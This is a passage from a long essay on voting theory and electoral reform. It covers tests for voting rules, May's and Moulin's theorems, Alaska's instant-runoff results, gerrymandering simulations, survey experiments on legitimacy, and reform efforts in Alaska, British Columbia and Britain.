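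Riker's case is weaker where voters have no real opinions, because a rule can't distort preferences that don't exist. Schumpeter's doubts about voters matter more there than Riker's doubts about rules. Both men thought elections were still useful for dismissing governments, and Lenz's finding that voters respond to performance supports that view. The evidence that voters look mainly at the last few months does not support it, since a government could then neglect the country for three years and recover in the fourth.

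Voters who take their views from a party leader pose a harder problem for anyone who treats votes as judgements about the common good, because the jury theorem requires voters to judge independently.

Arguments that everyone should have an equal say don't depend on voters having firm opinions on policy. Christiano's version does assume that people understand their own interests better than others do, and this assumption is less convincing if they adopt a view because their party holds it. But that gives nobody else a better claim to decide. Achen and Bartels warn that much of the consistency in the best-informed voters' views comes from party loyalty, so other voters should not follow them as if they were independent thinkers.

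Ingham's idea of control by many majorities requires voters to agree on a standard and vote by it. Lenz's results suggest that they seldom do so over policy, except perhaps the minority who care most about an issue. But officials don't know in advance which issues some voters will care about enough to vote on, and the members of Congress whom Grossback and colleagues studied changed their votes based on a guess. Voters may therefore have some control over a politician who expects them to punish him, even if they would not have done so.

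## Standards for judging a voting rule

Citizens can judge a voting rule by how it treats people and how its results respond when ballots change, without settling whether the public has a will or whether voters' opinions are firm. Theorists have turned many of these standards into exact tests. Felsenthal (2010) compared 17 procedures for electing one candidate against a list of 14 kinds of undesirable result, and preferred two that always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists.

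### The main tests

- **Equal treatment of voters (anonymity).** If two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- **Equal treatment of candidates (neutrality).** If every voter swaps two candidates' places on the ballot, those candidates swap places in the result.
- **More support never hurts (monotonicity).** If some voters move the winner up their rankings and change nothing else, the winner still wins.
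- **Voting never hurts the voter (participation).** Nobody gets a result they like less by casting a sincere ballot than by staying home.
- **Resistance to spoilers.** Suppose A would win if B were not running, and A beats B head-to-head. If B runs and loses, A still wins.
- **Electing the Condorcet winner** whenever there is one.
- **Proportionality.** When there are several seats to fill, each group's share of the seats is close to its share of the votes.

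The Electoral College fails the first test. In the earlier example with three equal states, the winner won one state by 51 to 49 and lost another by 80 to 20. If two of the winner's supporters in the first state swap ballots with two opponents in the second, the national totals don't change, but the first state flips and the other candidate wins the election.

The spoiler test from Holliday and Pacuit's *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) covers fewer cases than the ordinary meaning of "spoiler". In a majority cycle among three candidates, there is always a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner if majority rule decides between the remaining two. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the rule elects A. Without B, C would beat A. B still doesn't count as a spoiler under the test, because C loses to B and so B's presence isn't an unfair obstacle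 to C.

The table compares four ways of filling a single office on the tests. **Minimax** elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest.

| Test | Plurality rule | Instant runoff | Borda count | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of voters and candidates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More support never hurts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
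| Voting never hurts the voter | Yes | No | Yes | Only with three candidates or fewer |
| Resistance to spoilers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Elects the Condorcet winner | No | No | No | Yes |

The number of these tests a voting rule passes is a poor measure of its quality, because a test shows only whether a failure can ever happen. Citizens also need to know how often it happens and how much it matters. Plurality rule passes more of the tests than instant runoff does, but in recounts of real ballots it fails to elect the Condorcet winner far more often.

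### May's theorem

The tests don't conflict when there are only two options. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved that majority rule is then the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if an option wins or ties and one voter then switches to it, it wins outright.

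The proof is by contradiction. Suppose four of seven voters prefer A, three prefer B, and a rule still lets B win or tie. By anonymity and neutrality, the rule must let any candidate with three of the seven votes win or tie. Now suppose one of A's supporters switches to B. By positive responsiveness, B wins outright. But A now has three votes, so A should win or tie. The same contradiction arises for larger leads if more voters switch.

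Some familiar voting rules break one of May's conditions, though people may have good reasons to use them. Requiring 60 percent to pass a law favours the existing situation, which breaks neutrality. Declaring a tie whenever neither side has 60 percent breaks positive responsiveness, since one more vote usually leaves the tie in place.

Holliday and Pacuit extended the result to three options. They weakened positive responsiveness slightly, and added resistance to spoilers and a condition that a new voter who ranks the winner first can't make that candidate lose. Together with two technical conditions, these leave only minimax, apart from ways of breaking its ties. Under minimax, Yusra Arab would have won the 2021 Minneapolis council race instead of Robin Worlobah. The three leading candidates formed a cycle, and Arab's only loss among them was by 19 votes, against 73 for Worlobah and 225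 for Cam Gordon. Holliday and Pacuit don't claim that their finding settles which rule is best, because other lists of conditions lead to other rules.

### Two tests on the Alaska ballots

In Alaska's August 2022 election, instant runoff failed the tests about support and participation. Graham-Squire and McCune changed the ballots in two ways and reran the instant runoff each time. In the first rerun, 6,000 people who had ranked only Palin instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. In the second, 6,000 people who had ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third stayed home.

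| | Actual ballots | 6,000 Palin voters switch to Peltola | 6,000 Palin voters stay home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola, first choices | 75,799 | 81,799 | 75,799 |
| Palin, first choices | 58,973 | 52,973 | 52,973 |
| Begich, first choices | 53,810 | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| Eliminated | Begich | Palin | Palin |
| Final round | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 85,451 | Begich 81,859, Peltola 79,451 |

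In the first case, Peltola loses because of the extra support. Taking 6,000 votes from Palin puts Begich, the stronger opponent, into the final round. In the second case, the voters who stay home get their second choice, Begich, instead of their last choice, Peltola. Any number of voters from 5,164 to 8,407 would have the same effect in either case. With fewer, Begich still comes last, and with more, Peltola beats Begich.

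Nobody could have aimed for that range on polling day. The first change is also artificial, since a campaign that persuaded 6,000 Palin voters would probably have persuaded some of Begich's voters too. A stronger complaint is that Peltola benefited from Palin's strength in the official count, so Palin voters who liked Begich second best helped to elect the candidate they liked least. Graham-Squire and McCune consider it reasonable to reject instant runoffs over such cases, but also reasonable to accept the cases as rare products of close elections.

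### Moulin's theorem

Switching to a Condorcet method would have prevented both oddities in Alaska, where only three candidates remained. But Alaska's system normally sends four candidates to the general election, and the economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, any Condorcet method that always names one winner can fail the participation test.

The proof starts with 15 voters:

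| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, D, C, B |
| 3 | A, D, B, C |
| 5 | D, B, C, A |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |

Suppose that, head to head, B and C each beat A by 3 votes, A beats D by 5, D beats both B and C by 7, and B beats C by 9. There is no Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet method may elect anyone. If it elects D, suppose four more people then vote, ranking D first and A second. A now beats every rival by one vote, so the method must elect A. The four new voters have made their favourite lose by voting, so a Condorcet method that passes the participation test can't elect D in the original election. Similar additions rule out B and C, so the method must elect A.

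If four voters with the ranking C, A, B, D join the original 15, the same method rules out A and C.

| Electorate | If the rule elects | Add these voters | Condorcet winner is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 voters | D | 4 with D, A, B, C | A |
| 15 voters | B | 6 with B, D, A, C | D |
| 15 voters | C | 6 with C, D, A, B | D |
| 19 voters | A | 6 with A, C, B, D | C |
| 19 voters | C | 4 with C, B, A, D | B |

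The rule must therefore elect A when the 15 people vote and either B or D when all 19 do. The four who joined prefer A to both B and D, so they would have done better by not voting.

This argument uses electorates of up to 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, and found a proof that needs only 12 voters. For four candidates and up to 11 voters, the program produced a Condorcet method that passes the test, in the form of a table with more than 1.2 million entries. A small committee could use this method, but it would be hard to explain. With three candidates, minimax with a fixed order for breaking ties passes the test.

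The theorem matters less than it may seem to, because the failure it describes requires a cycle or a tie, and cycles are rare in ranked elections for public office. If a Condorcet winner exists both before and after someone votes, voting can't have given that person a worse result, because a sincere ballot can't help a less preferred candidate overtake a more preferred one. Instant runoffs, by contrast, can fail the test even when there is a clear Condorcet winner, as Alaska's did.

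Condorcet methods also have trouble when officials combine electorates. Suppose minimax counts the votes in two towns.

| Voters | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 5 | 0 |
| Y, Z, X | 4 | 0 |
| Z, X, Y | 4 | 3 |
| X, Z, Y | 0 | 4 |

X wins Town 1, where the candidates form a cycle and X has the smallest loss, and Town 2, where X beats both rivals. But if the towns count their ballots together, Z beats each rival by 11 votes to 9. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) show in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that every Condorcet method can produce such a reversal with eight or more voters. Plurality rule and the Borda count can't, because they only add up points.

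Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If 60 percent of a town's voters want one slate of councillors and 40 percent want another, filling each of five seats by majority vote gives the first group all five, while a proportional rule gives it three. A town can have some of both by electing the council proportionally and letting a majority of councillors decide each question.

### Checks on a particular result

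Most citizens will never compare theorems about voting rules, but they can check actual elections more easily. Where officials publish full rankings, anyone can test whether another defensible rule would have changed the winner. A defensible rule is one that treats voters and candidates equally and that people could reasonably have adopted before the election. If every such rule elects the same candidate, the loser has little reason to complain about the method. If the rules elect different candidates, as in Alaska, the winner still has legal authority but should be modest about claiming to be the majority's choice.

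A district map can be judged by comparing it with maps drawn without trying to help a party. A party that wins 10 of 15 districts may owe its seats to where its voters live, or to the people who drew the lines. Researchers can program a computer to draw thousands of maps that follow the state's legal requirements, such as equal populations, and then count past votes within each map's districts. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (2025) uses 5,000 simulated maps for each state and round of redistricting. If the official map resembles the simulated ones in other respects but gives one party an unusual number of seats, geography and legal requirements don't explain the advantage.

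*Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (2026) applies this reasoning to the three congressional maps that Ohio has adopted since the 2020 census. It concludes that the latest map, which the state's redistricting commission adopted unanimously in October 2025, appears designed to elect ten Republicans and five Democrats. A unanimous vote therefore isn't enough to show that a map is neutral.

The results of this check depend on the information researchers use. An earlier set of simulated Ohio maps was made before the first of the three official maps, so it couldn't take account of the non-partisan aims that legislators later expressed. The results also depend on which past election supplies the votes. In New Hampshire, *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) found that maps for the State Senate and Executive Council were often outliers in the Republicans' favour. But an official map that was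 at the Republican edge of the simulated maps when tested with votes from close elections could be in the middle, or lean Democratic, when tested with votes from landslides.

A map that is typical of the simulated ones can still be unfair by other tests. Suppose a party has 35 percent of the vote in every part of a state. It loses every district on all 5,000 simulated maps, so an official map that gives it no seats looks normal, although more than a third of voters elect nobody. Simulation helps detect manipulated district lines, but not a lack of proportionality caused by single-member districts themselves.

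A third check is whether a majority can remove the government, and how large that majority has to be. In district systems, analysts can estimate the swing the opposition needs, as Axios did for the US House. In proportional systems, the answer also depends on how parties bargain after the election, as in New Zealand in 2026. A rule can therefore do well on proportionality but badly on this check.

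Finally, citizens can ask whether the people who chose a rule knew whom it would help. Missouri's legislators did in 2025, when the state drew a new congressional map to give Republicans an edge, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court again blocks Missouri's new congressional map* (2026). The Court's stated reason for blocking the map was that ordering Missouri to restore it "would usher in electoral chaos", which concerns disruption, not fairness. Bad motives don't prove that a rule is bad, since a party may gain from a fair reform, but they are a good reason to apply the other checks more carefully.

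### Choosing a rule needs a rule

If the tests conflict, people have to decide which ones matter most, and they may want to vote on it. Then they need a rule for counting those votes. Suppose 100 people rank three methods:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Plurality rule | Head-to-head comparison | Instant runoff |
| 35 | Instant runoff | Head-to-head comparison | Plurality rule |
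| 25 | Head-to-head comparison | Instant runoff | Plurality rule |

Suppose 100 people vote on whether to use plurality rule, an instant runoff or head-to-head comparison. Under plurality rule, plurality rule wins with 40 first choices. Under an instant runoff, head-to-head comparison is eliminated and the instant runoff then beats plurality rule by 60 to 40. Under head-to-head comparison, head-to-head comparison beats plurality rule by 60 to 40 and the instant runoff by 65 to 35. Each rule wins when it is used to count the ballots, so the vote cannot decide between them unless people have already agreed how to count it.

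In practice, a country can choose its voting rule by a majority vote between the existing rule and one proposed replacement, since May's theorem supports majority rule for two options. Alaskans did roughly that in 2024 and 2026. But somebody has to decide which replacement goes on the ballot, and a different one might have won.

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose letting the ballots decide. Their method has four steps:

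1. Split the ballots at random into two halves.
2. Apply each rule under consideration to each half, to get two rankings of the candidates.
3. Count the pairs of candidates that the two rankings put in opposite orders. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts as half.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and pick the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

One standard for a voting rule is consistency, meaning that it should give much the same result if a similar group of people voted again. Unacceptable rules have to be excluded before the comparison, because a rule that always ranked the candidates alphabetically would be perfectly consistent. In tests with artificial data that had a true ranking, the rule best suited to finding that ranking was also the most consistent.

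Berker and colleagues tried the method on 25 American local elections from 2008 to 2012, all of which used instant runoffs and which had between 4 and 25 candidates and between 2,477 and 262,312 voters. In 21 of the elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings in both halves for all ten random splits, but it was not always the same rule. In some elections the instant runoff was the least consistent rule. This is a fair criticism of using instant runoffs to rank a long list of candidates, but a weaker criticism of using them to choose a winner, because the measure counts a disagreement about ninth and tenth place as much as one about first and second.

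The method wouldn't have settled the argument in Alaska. Palin's lead over Begich in first choices, which decided who was eliminated, would be about 2,600 in each half, and chance would typically move it by fewer than 200. The other deciding margins are large too. Plurality rule, the instant runoff, head-to-head comparison and the Borda count would therefore each almost always give the same result in both halves, which would be no reason to prefer one to another. Comparing random halves helps to measure noise, but it can't resolve the dispute between Begich's and Peltola's supporters about what should count.

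Extra support for a candidate can also change which rule the method picks, and so hurt that candidate even if every rule on the list is monotonic. Berker and colleagues found this to be rare on real and simulated data. They also treat ballots as fixed, though people who knew that the rule depended on the ballots might vote differently. Somebody still has to choose the list of rules and the measure of disagreement, so the method only partly solves the problem of choosing a rule.

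### Choosing before knowing one's side

Another way to stop the regress is to choose the rule before anyone knows whom it will favour. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A rule will govern many future decisions, and people can't foresee which side they will be on in most of them, so they might agree unanimously on a rule even though they would never agree on the policies. In this theory, unanimity needs no further justification because no one has imposed the rule on anyone else.

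Buchanan and Tullock expected people to weigh two costs when choosing how many votes a proposal should need. The fewer votes it needs, the more often others can impose decisions on you, but requiring more votes means that reaching any decision takes more time and bargaining. The best threshold has the lowest total cost, and they saw no reason why it should always be a simple majority.

Rae, also writing in the 1960s, likewise based his argument for majority rule on what someone would choose without knowing which side they would be on, but he ignored the time and effort spent on bargaining. He assumed that having an unwanted proposal imposed on you is exactly as bad as failing to get one you want. A committee of five shows how much depends on this assumption. If each member is equally likely to be for or against a proposal, independently of the others, there are 32 equally likely patterns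 of opinion.

| Votes needed | Patterns where a member wants the proposal and it fails | Patterns where a member opposes it and it passes | Total cost if both are equally bad | Total cost if imposition is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Majority rule is best if having an unwanted change imposed is as bad as having a wanted change blocked, but requiring four votes out of five is best if imposition is three times as bad. A simple majority could therefore be reasonable for ordinary budgets and a higher threshold for changes to basic rights. Many constitutions follow this pattern, although a high threshold also protects bad laws already in force.

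The theory's weak point is its assumption of uncertainty, because people usually have some idea of a voting rule's effects when they choose it. Legislators redrawing a map have detailed data, and a member of a small religious minority can predict being outvoted on religious questions for decades. Such a person has no reason to think like one of five interchangeable committee members. Most citizens also never agreed to the constitutions they live under. The theory is more useful as advice, for example to delay a new rule until several elections have passed, so that the politicians adopting it are less sure who will gain.

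### A Condorcet method for four-candidate finals

Reformers have recently tried to design Condorcet methods that voters could understand. In *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, Holliday (2025) defends one for general elections with four candidates, like Alaska's. It elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins or, if several tie, the one among them with the smallest head-to-head loss.

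Four candidates make six pairs, so there are six losses among them. That is too few for everyone to lose twice, so someone always has at most one loss. Candidates tied for the most wins therefore have one loss each, and the one who lost by less is elected. In the 15-voter example, B and D have two wins each. D lost by 5 votes and B by 7, so D wins. If the four voters who rank D first and A second then arrive, A becomes the Condorcet winner and is elected. Holliday's method thus fails the participation test, as any Condorcet method with four candidates must by Moulin's theorem, but it fails only when there is a cycle.

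In Alaska, the method would have elected Begich even if 20,000 Peltola supporters had moved him from second place to last, the tactic that beats him under the Borda count. Palin would then have beaten Begich by 2,401 votes, creating a cycle. Begich would still have won because his loss would have been smaller than Peltola's loss to him (8,408 votes) and Palin's loss to Peltola (5,240). If at least 21,420 supporters had done this, Palin would have had the smallest loss and won. Peltola's supporters could not have elected Peltola by rearranging the other two candidates, and they risked electing the one most of them liked least.

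*Bracket Voting* (Foley, 2026) instead proposes structuring elections among the same four candidates like sports tournaments. A Condorcet winner would win any knockout tournament if voters' preferences stayed the same, since no opponent could beat that candidate. If majority preferences formed a cycle, the winner could depend on who met whom first, which would give some agenda control to whoever set the bracket.

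*Reform for Realists* (Parsons and Hutchinson, 2025) argues that Condorcet methods aren't ready for government elections because nobody can yet predict their benefits with enough confidence. It suggests studying private organisations that use them, then trying them in cities before any state adopts them. Caution is reasonable about how campaigns and voters would adapt, since old ballots can't show that. There is less reason for caution about the counting itself, because officials who already collect rankings could publish the head-to-head results beside the official ones without changing who wins.

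## How citizens judge and choose voting rules in practice

Theorists test voting rules without considering which party a rule helps. Citizens find that harder to ignore, because they usually learn how a rule works from a result that pleased or annoyed them. Researchers have tried to measure how much people's opinion of a rule depends on who won.

### Losers and inversions

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result "losers' consent." Surveys have long found losers less content than winners. In a 1997 study of eleven European democracies, Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory found that losers were less dissatisfied where institutions shared power more widely, as proportional systems tend to do. This is only modest evidence that a proportional rule makes losing easier to bear, because the sample is small and the countries differ in many other ways.

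Experiments can separate the effect of winning from the effect of the rule. Carey, Helmke and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Electoral Inversions on Democratic Legitimacy*, asked Americans to imagine that one party's candidate had won the Electoral College in 2020. They randomly varied the winning party and the winner's margin in the national popular vote. The first experiment, in March 2020, had 3,395 participants from a nationally representative panel. The second, in May, had 7,749 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Participants rated how rightful, legitimate and fair the victory was, and the researchers averaged the answers on a four-point scale.

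The table shows how much two changes moved the average rating. The second row compares a winner who lost the popular vote by one percentage point with a winner who won it by one point.

| Change | Democrats, March | Democrats, May | Republicans, March | Republicans, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner is from the participant's own party | +0.49 | +0.31 | +0.32 | +0.17 |
| Winner lost the popular vote | −0.87 | −0.49 | +0.05 | −0.11 |

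Both parties' supporters preferred their own side to win, but Democrats cared more about the popular vote. Together, the effects of party and popular vote imply that Democrats in March rated a Democratic president who had lost the popular vote about 0.4 points below a Republican who had won it. Adding the effects is reasonable because neither party's supporters marked down inversions more heavily when the other side gained. Among Republicans, an inversion had no measurable effect in the March experiment, and its effect in May was about a fifth of the one among Democrats.

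Democrats had more reason than Republicans to notice the principle, because they lost the presidency in the inversions of 2000 and 2016. The difference between the parties therefore may not mean that Democrats judge by principle and Republicans by results. A one-point inversion lowered the rating by 0.21 among Democrats who knew little about politics and by 0.56 among those who knew a lot. Well-informed Democrats may understand the principle better, or they may have heard more Democratic politicians complain about inversions.

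Some evidence favours the explanation that people support voting rules that help their party. In May the researchers reminded a random half of participants that Donald Trump had lost the popular vote in 2016. The reminder reduced Republicans' support for replacing the Electoral College and had no effect on Democrats' support. Gallup polls had already recorded a much larger shift. In 2011, 54 percent of Republicans wanted the popular vote to decide the presidency, but only 19 percent did soon after Trump's victory in 2016, although the Electoral College worked the same way in both years. Carey and colleagues suggested elsewhere that Democrats might also come to accept inversions if one put a Democrat in office.

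Participants distinguished between "unfair" and "illegitimate". In March, an inversion reduced the share who called the victory fair by 24 percentage points, but the share who called the presidency legitimate by only 14. Many people seem able to accept a result's authority while thinking the voting rule is bad, which is the attitude Waldron and Christiano ask of outvoted citizens.

Winning the election while losing the popular vote by five points did little more damage than losing it by one point, so people seem to have judged only whether the candidate with the most votes won. These were reactions to an imagined election with unnamed candidates, though, and people argue for months about what a real election meant.

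### Fairness or advantage?

Support for proportional rules raises the same problem. *Why we need a National Commission on UK electoral reform* (Icoz, 2026) reports that British support for changing the voting system has doubled since 2011, to 53 percent. The 2024 election, in which Labour won 63 percent of the seats with 33.7 percent of the vote, gave people a principled reason to change their minds. But it also gave supporters of every other party a reason to feel cheated, and a poll taken at one moment can't separate these two reasons.

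In *Citizens' preferences about voting rules* (2015), André Blais and colleagues studied the motives more directly, using an online experiment during France's 2012 presidential election. They concluded that people leaned toward rules that helped the candidates they liked, but that ideology and a wish to vote sincerely also mattered.

Parties have changed their positions on voting rules more openly. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing populist party, used to support proportional representation, but Icoz reports that it recently dropped the policy, after a September 2025 projection gave it 48 percent of the seats with 27 percent of the vote. Surveys of the same Reform voters before and after the switch would show whether they followed the party, as Lenz's work on policy opinions suggests many would.

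### Alaska votes on its system three times

Alaskans adopted open primaries and ranked general elections in 2020 with 50.55 percent of the vote. In 2024 they rejected repeal by 743 votes. In November 2026 they rejected repeal again, narrowly, according to an election-night report (Stone, 2026, *Early results show Alaskans narrowly rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting*).

The repeal campaign was partisan. Stone describes the measure's backers as mainly Republicans, and Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026) reports that Trump opposed the system and Elon Musk donated to the repeal effort. Voters were less partisan. Trump won about 184,000 votes in Alaska in 2024, and repeal got 160,230 on the same day, so at least 24,000 of Trump's voters did not vote for repeal.

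A dispute in Alaska's 2026 Senate race gave Republicans a new complaint. A retired teacher named Dan J. Sullivan, also a Republican, entered the primary against the incumbent, Dan S. Sullivan. The senator's allies accused the teacher of being a sham candidate working with Democrats to confuse voters and help Mary Peltola. According to Fortune (2026), both the teacher and Peltola's campaign denied it. An elections official removed him from the ballot, the Alaska Supreme Court ordered his return, and both Sullivans reached the general election.

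McKinnon (2026), in *Alaska's Senate Race Just Got More Confusing*, reports the Republican claim that a second candidate named Sullivan would split their vote with Senator Sullivan. Ranked ballots are supposed to prevent this. Suppose 490 of 1,000 voters rank Peltola first, 480 the senator and 30 the other Sullivan. Peltola wins under plurality rule. Under an instant runoff, the senator wins by 505 to 490 if 25 of the 30 rank him second and the other five rank no one else. But if 21 of the 30 rank no one else, perhaps because they thought they had already voted for the senator, and the other nine rank him second, Peltola wins by 490 to 489. Similar names could therefore still hurt the senator under an instant runoff, though less than under plurality rule.

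They probably didn't decide this race. Peltola had 49.84 percent of first choices in the count that Percival reported. If the final figures were close to that, the senator would have needed more than 99 percent of the other voters to rank him above her to win.

Alaskans voted on repeal on the same day as the Senate race, before they knew whom the system would help. This is a little like Buchanan and Tullock's idea of choosing a rule under uncertainty, although most voters could guess. The 2026 measure would have ended open primaries and ranked voting and repealed some campaign disclosure rules, so voters had to judge all three changes together. Someone who liked open primaries but disliked ranking could not vote to keep only the primaries, and a majority for keeping the package doesn't prove that a majority supported each part.

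### The citizens' assembly in British Columbia

In 1996 the Liberal Party of British Columbia, Canada, won the most votes but lost the election. Its leader, Gordon Campbell, promised to let ordinary citizens review the voting system. He kept the promise after the 2001 election, even though plurality rule had just given the Liberals 77 of the 79 seats with 57.6 percent of the vote.

The assembly had 160 members besides its chair. Officials chose them largely by lot, with a man and a woman from each district and two Indigenous members, and barred politicians from taking part. The members spent most of 2004 studying voting systems, holding public hearings and debating. They wanted proportional results, local representatives and more choice for voters. They then developed in detail two systems that might meet these goals, the single transferable vote and a mixed-member system like New Zealand's.

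The members preferred the transferable vote to the mixed system by 123 to 31, and voted by 146 to 7 to recommend it to the province. With majorities this large, agenda control through a different order of votes would almost certainly not have changed the recommendation.

In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7 percent of voters supported the change, almost exactly the share that had given the Liberals nearly every seat four years earlier. The proposal failed because the government had required 60 percent of the total vote, as well as majorities in 60 percent of districts. It met the second requirement easily, winning majorities in 77 of the 79 districts.

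The government held a second referendum on the transferable vote in 2009, and support fell to 39 percent. The question had changed from a yes or no on the assembly's proposal to a choice between two named systems, and people remembered the assembly less clearly. Supporters of the 60 percent threshold could say that it had prevented a major change based on temporary support. Reformers could reply that voters might have grown used to the new system, as New Zealanders did. Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues surveyed voters in 2005 and found that many knew little about the proposal, and that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to support it. Much of the 57.7 percent support in 2005 may therefore have reflected trust in the assembly more than a judgement about the transferable vote.

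### Britain's pledge

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told Labour's conference on 29 September 2026 that the party would fight the next election committed to changing the voting system "so that everyone's vote counts". He also announced a national commission on electoral reform and invited every party to take part (Warner 2026, *Andy Burnham says Labour will run on a manifesto*). The pledge did not name a replacement for first past the post.

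The commission has not yet started work. APPG for Fair Elections' *The PM’s National Commission announcement, and what has happened since then* (2026), published by a group of MPs and peers who favour reform, thought on 30 November that a launch before Christmas was possible. Two days later, campaigners were still waiting to learn who would chair it or sit on it, according to Platts (2026), in *How will the national commission on electoral reform work?*

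In 2022, when Labour was well ahead in the polls, Burnham argued that proportional representation could help keep the Conservatives out of power, as HuffPost UK's *Keir Starmer On Collision Course With Party Members* reported. In 2025 he called it dangerous to keep a system that can give a party a majority of seats on a minority of the vote, and warned of an election between progressive values and "something much darker", according to *Andy Burnham criticises ‘climate of fear’ in Labour* (2025). These statements appeal to both fairness and fear of a rival's victory, though his support for reform predates the projection that Reform UK might win.

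Voting rules are also hard to judge by which parties they keep out. Icoz cites an estimate that Britain's switch to proportional rules for European elections in 1999 raised the right-wing populist vote by 13.5 percent. Yet under first past the post, a populist party could now come close to governing alone with about a quarter of the vote.

Labour MPs have a stake in whether the voting rule changes, because about 190 of them owe their seats to the present one. A strictly proportional result in 2024 would have given the party about 220 of the 650 seats instead of about 410. Politics Home's *Burnham Faces Labour MP Resistence On Electoral Reform* (2026) reports that not all Labour MPs want to change the rule, but 101 of them were among the 193 who signed an amendment in September calling for a commission.

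*Could This Be Burnham's Biggest Own Goal?* (Kieran, 2026) reports that Burnham told the Commons "there needs to be a mandate to make that change". A manifesto pledge gives voters a chance to consider the idea, which meets Kelley's modest standard. Winning on that pledge would be weak evidence that a majority wanted the change, especially if Labour again won most of the seats with a third of the votes. A referendum on a specific replacement would be a more direct test. Britain held one in 2011 on instant-runoff voting, which is not proportional, and 68 percent voted against it.

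### Who should choose, and by what majority?

| Who decides | Stake in the outcome | Knowledge of the options | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | High, since members won under the existing rule | Detailed, including which party would gain | Usually a simple majority of members |
| Voters in a referendum | Indirect, through the party they support | Often slight | Half the votes in Alaska, 60 percent in British Columbia |
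| Citizens' assembly | Low, if politicians can't join | High, after months of study | The assembly usually only recommends |

Legislatures can change voting rules quickly, and a later majority can undo the change just as quickly. President François Mitterrand switched French parliamentary elections to proportional representation in 1986, and Icoz notes that France reversed the change within two years. Constitutional rules are much harder to change. About 65 percent of American adults want the winner of the popular vote to become president, according to a Pew poll cited by the Center for Effective Government. But a constitutional amendment normally needs the support of two thirds of both chambers of Congress and three quarters of the states. More than 700 proposals to reform or abolish the Electoral College have come before Congress in two centuries.

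The threshold can matter more than the campaign:

| Vote on changing the system | Support for change | Half the votes needed | 60 percent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 2020 | 50.55% | Passes | Fails |
| New Zealand, 1993 | 53.9% | Passes | Fails |
| British Columbia, 2005 | 57.7% | Passes | Fails |
| Alaska, 2024 (repeal) | 49.9% | Fails | Fails |

If changing a voting rule had always required 60 percent of the vote, New Zealand would have kept first past the post and Alaska would have kept its party primaries. But voters seldom had to approve those older rules by 60 percent. Under a simple majority, a few votes can decide whether a system survives, as in Alaska in 2024. One compromise would be to require two simple majorities several years apart. This would make a brief shift in opinion less likely to decide the outcome, and it would not give a minority a permanent veto.

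New Zealand used a Royal Commission and two referendums to choose its voting rule. Politics Home credits the commission, which sat in the 1980s, with laying the groundwork. In 1992 voters said whether they wanted change and picked their preferred alternative from those on offer. In 1993 they chose between that alternative and the existing system.

### Can citizens apply the theorists' standards?

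The best evidence that citizens can judge voting rules comes from citizens' assemblies. Patrick Fournier and colleagues studied those in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands in *When Citizens Decide* (2011), and found that members learned a great deal and made choices consistent with the aims they had set. Informed citizens still didn't all choose the same system. Ontario's assembly recommended a mixed-member system in 2007 by 94 votes to 8, but only 37 percent of the province's voters supported it. People who agree on which aims matter may still weigh them differently, and theorists have the same difficulty with their own tests of voting rules.

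Surveys suggest that most voters, who will never study voting rules at length, can still apply simple standards, such as that the candidate with the most votes should win. They apply these standards more firmly when their own side has suffered. There is little sign that they use subtler tests, such as whether extra support can hurt a candidate. Alaska's instant runoff failed that test in August 2022, yet in the Sentinel's account of the 2026 campaign, supporters argued that the system gives voters more choice, rewards broad coalitions and moderates the legislature, while opponents argued that it is confusing. Confusion deserves more attention than theorists usually give it, since a voter who misunderstands the ballot may fail to record a preference at all.

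The MPs and peers who want reform in Britain have proposed that the commission first agree on criteria for a voting system, then ask whether first past the post meets them, whether other systems might do better, and which would be best on balance. Burnham has already answered the question about first past the post with his pledge, so opponents may doubt that the commission is open to keeping it. Agreeing on criteria first is still sensible. The commission could make the process more convincing by publishing its criteria and their weights before anyone calculates how many seats each party would win under the alternatives.
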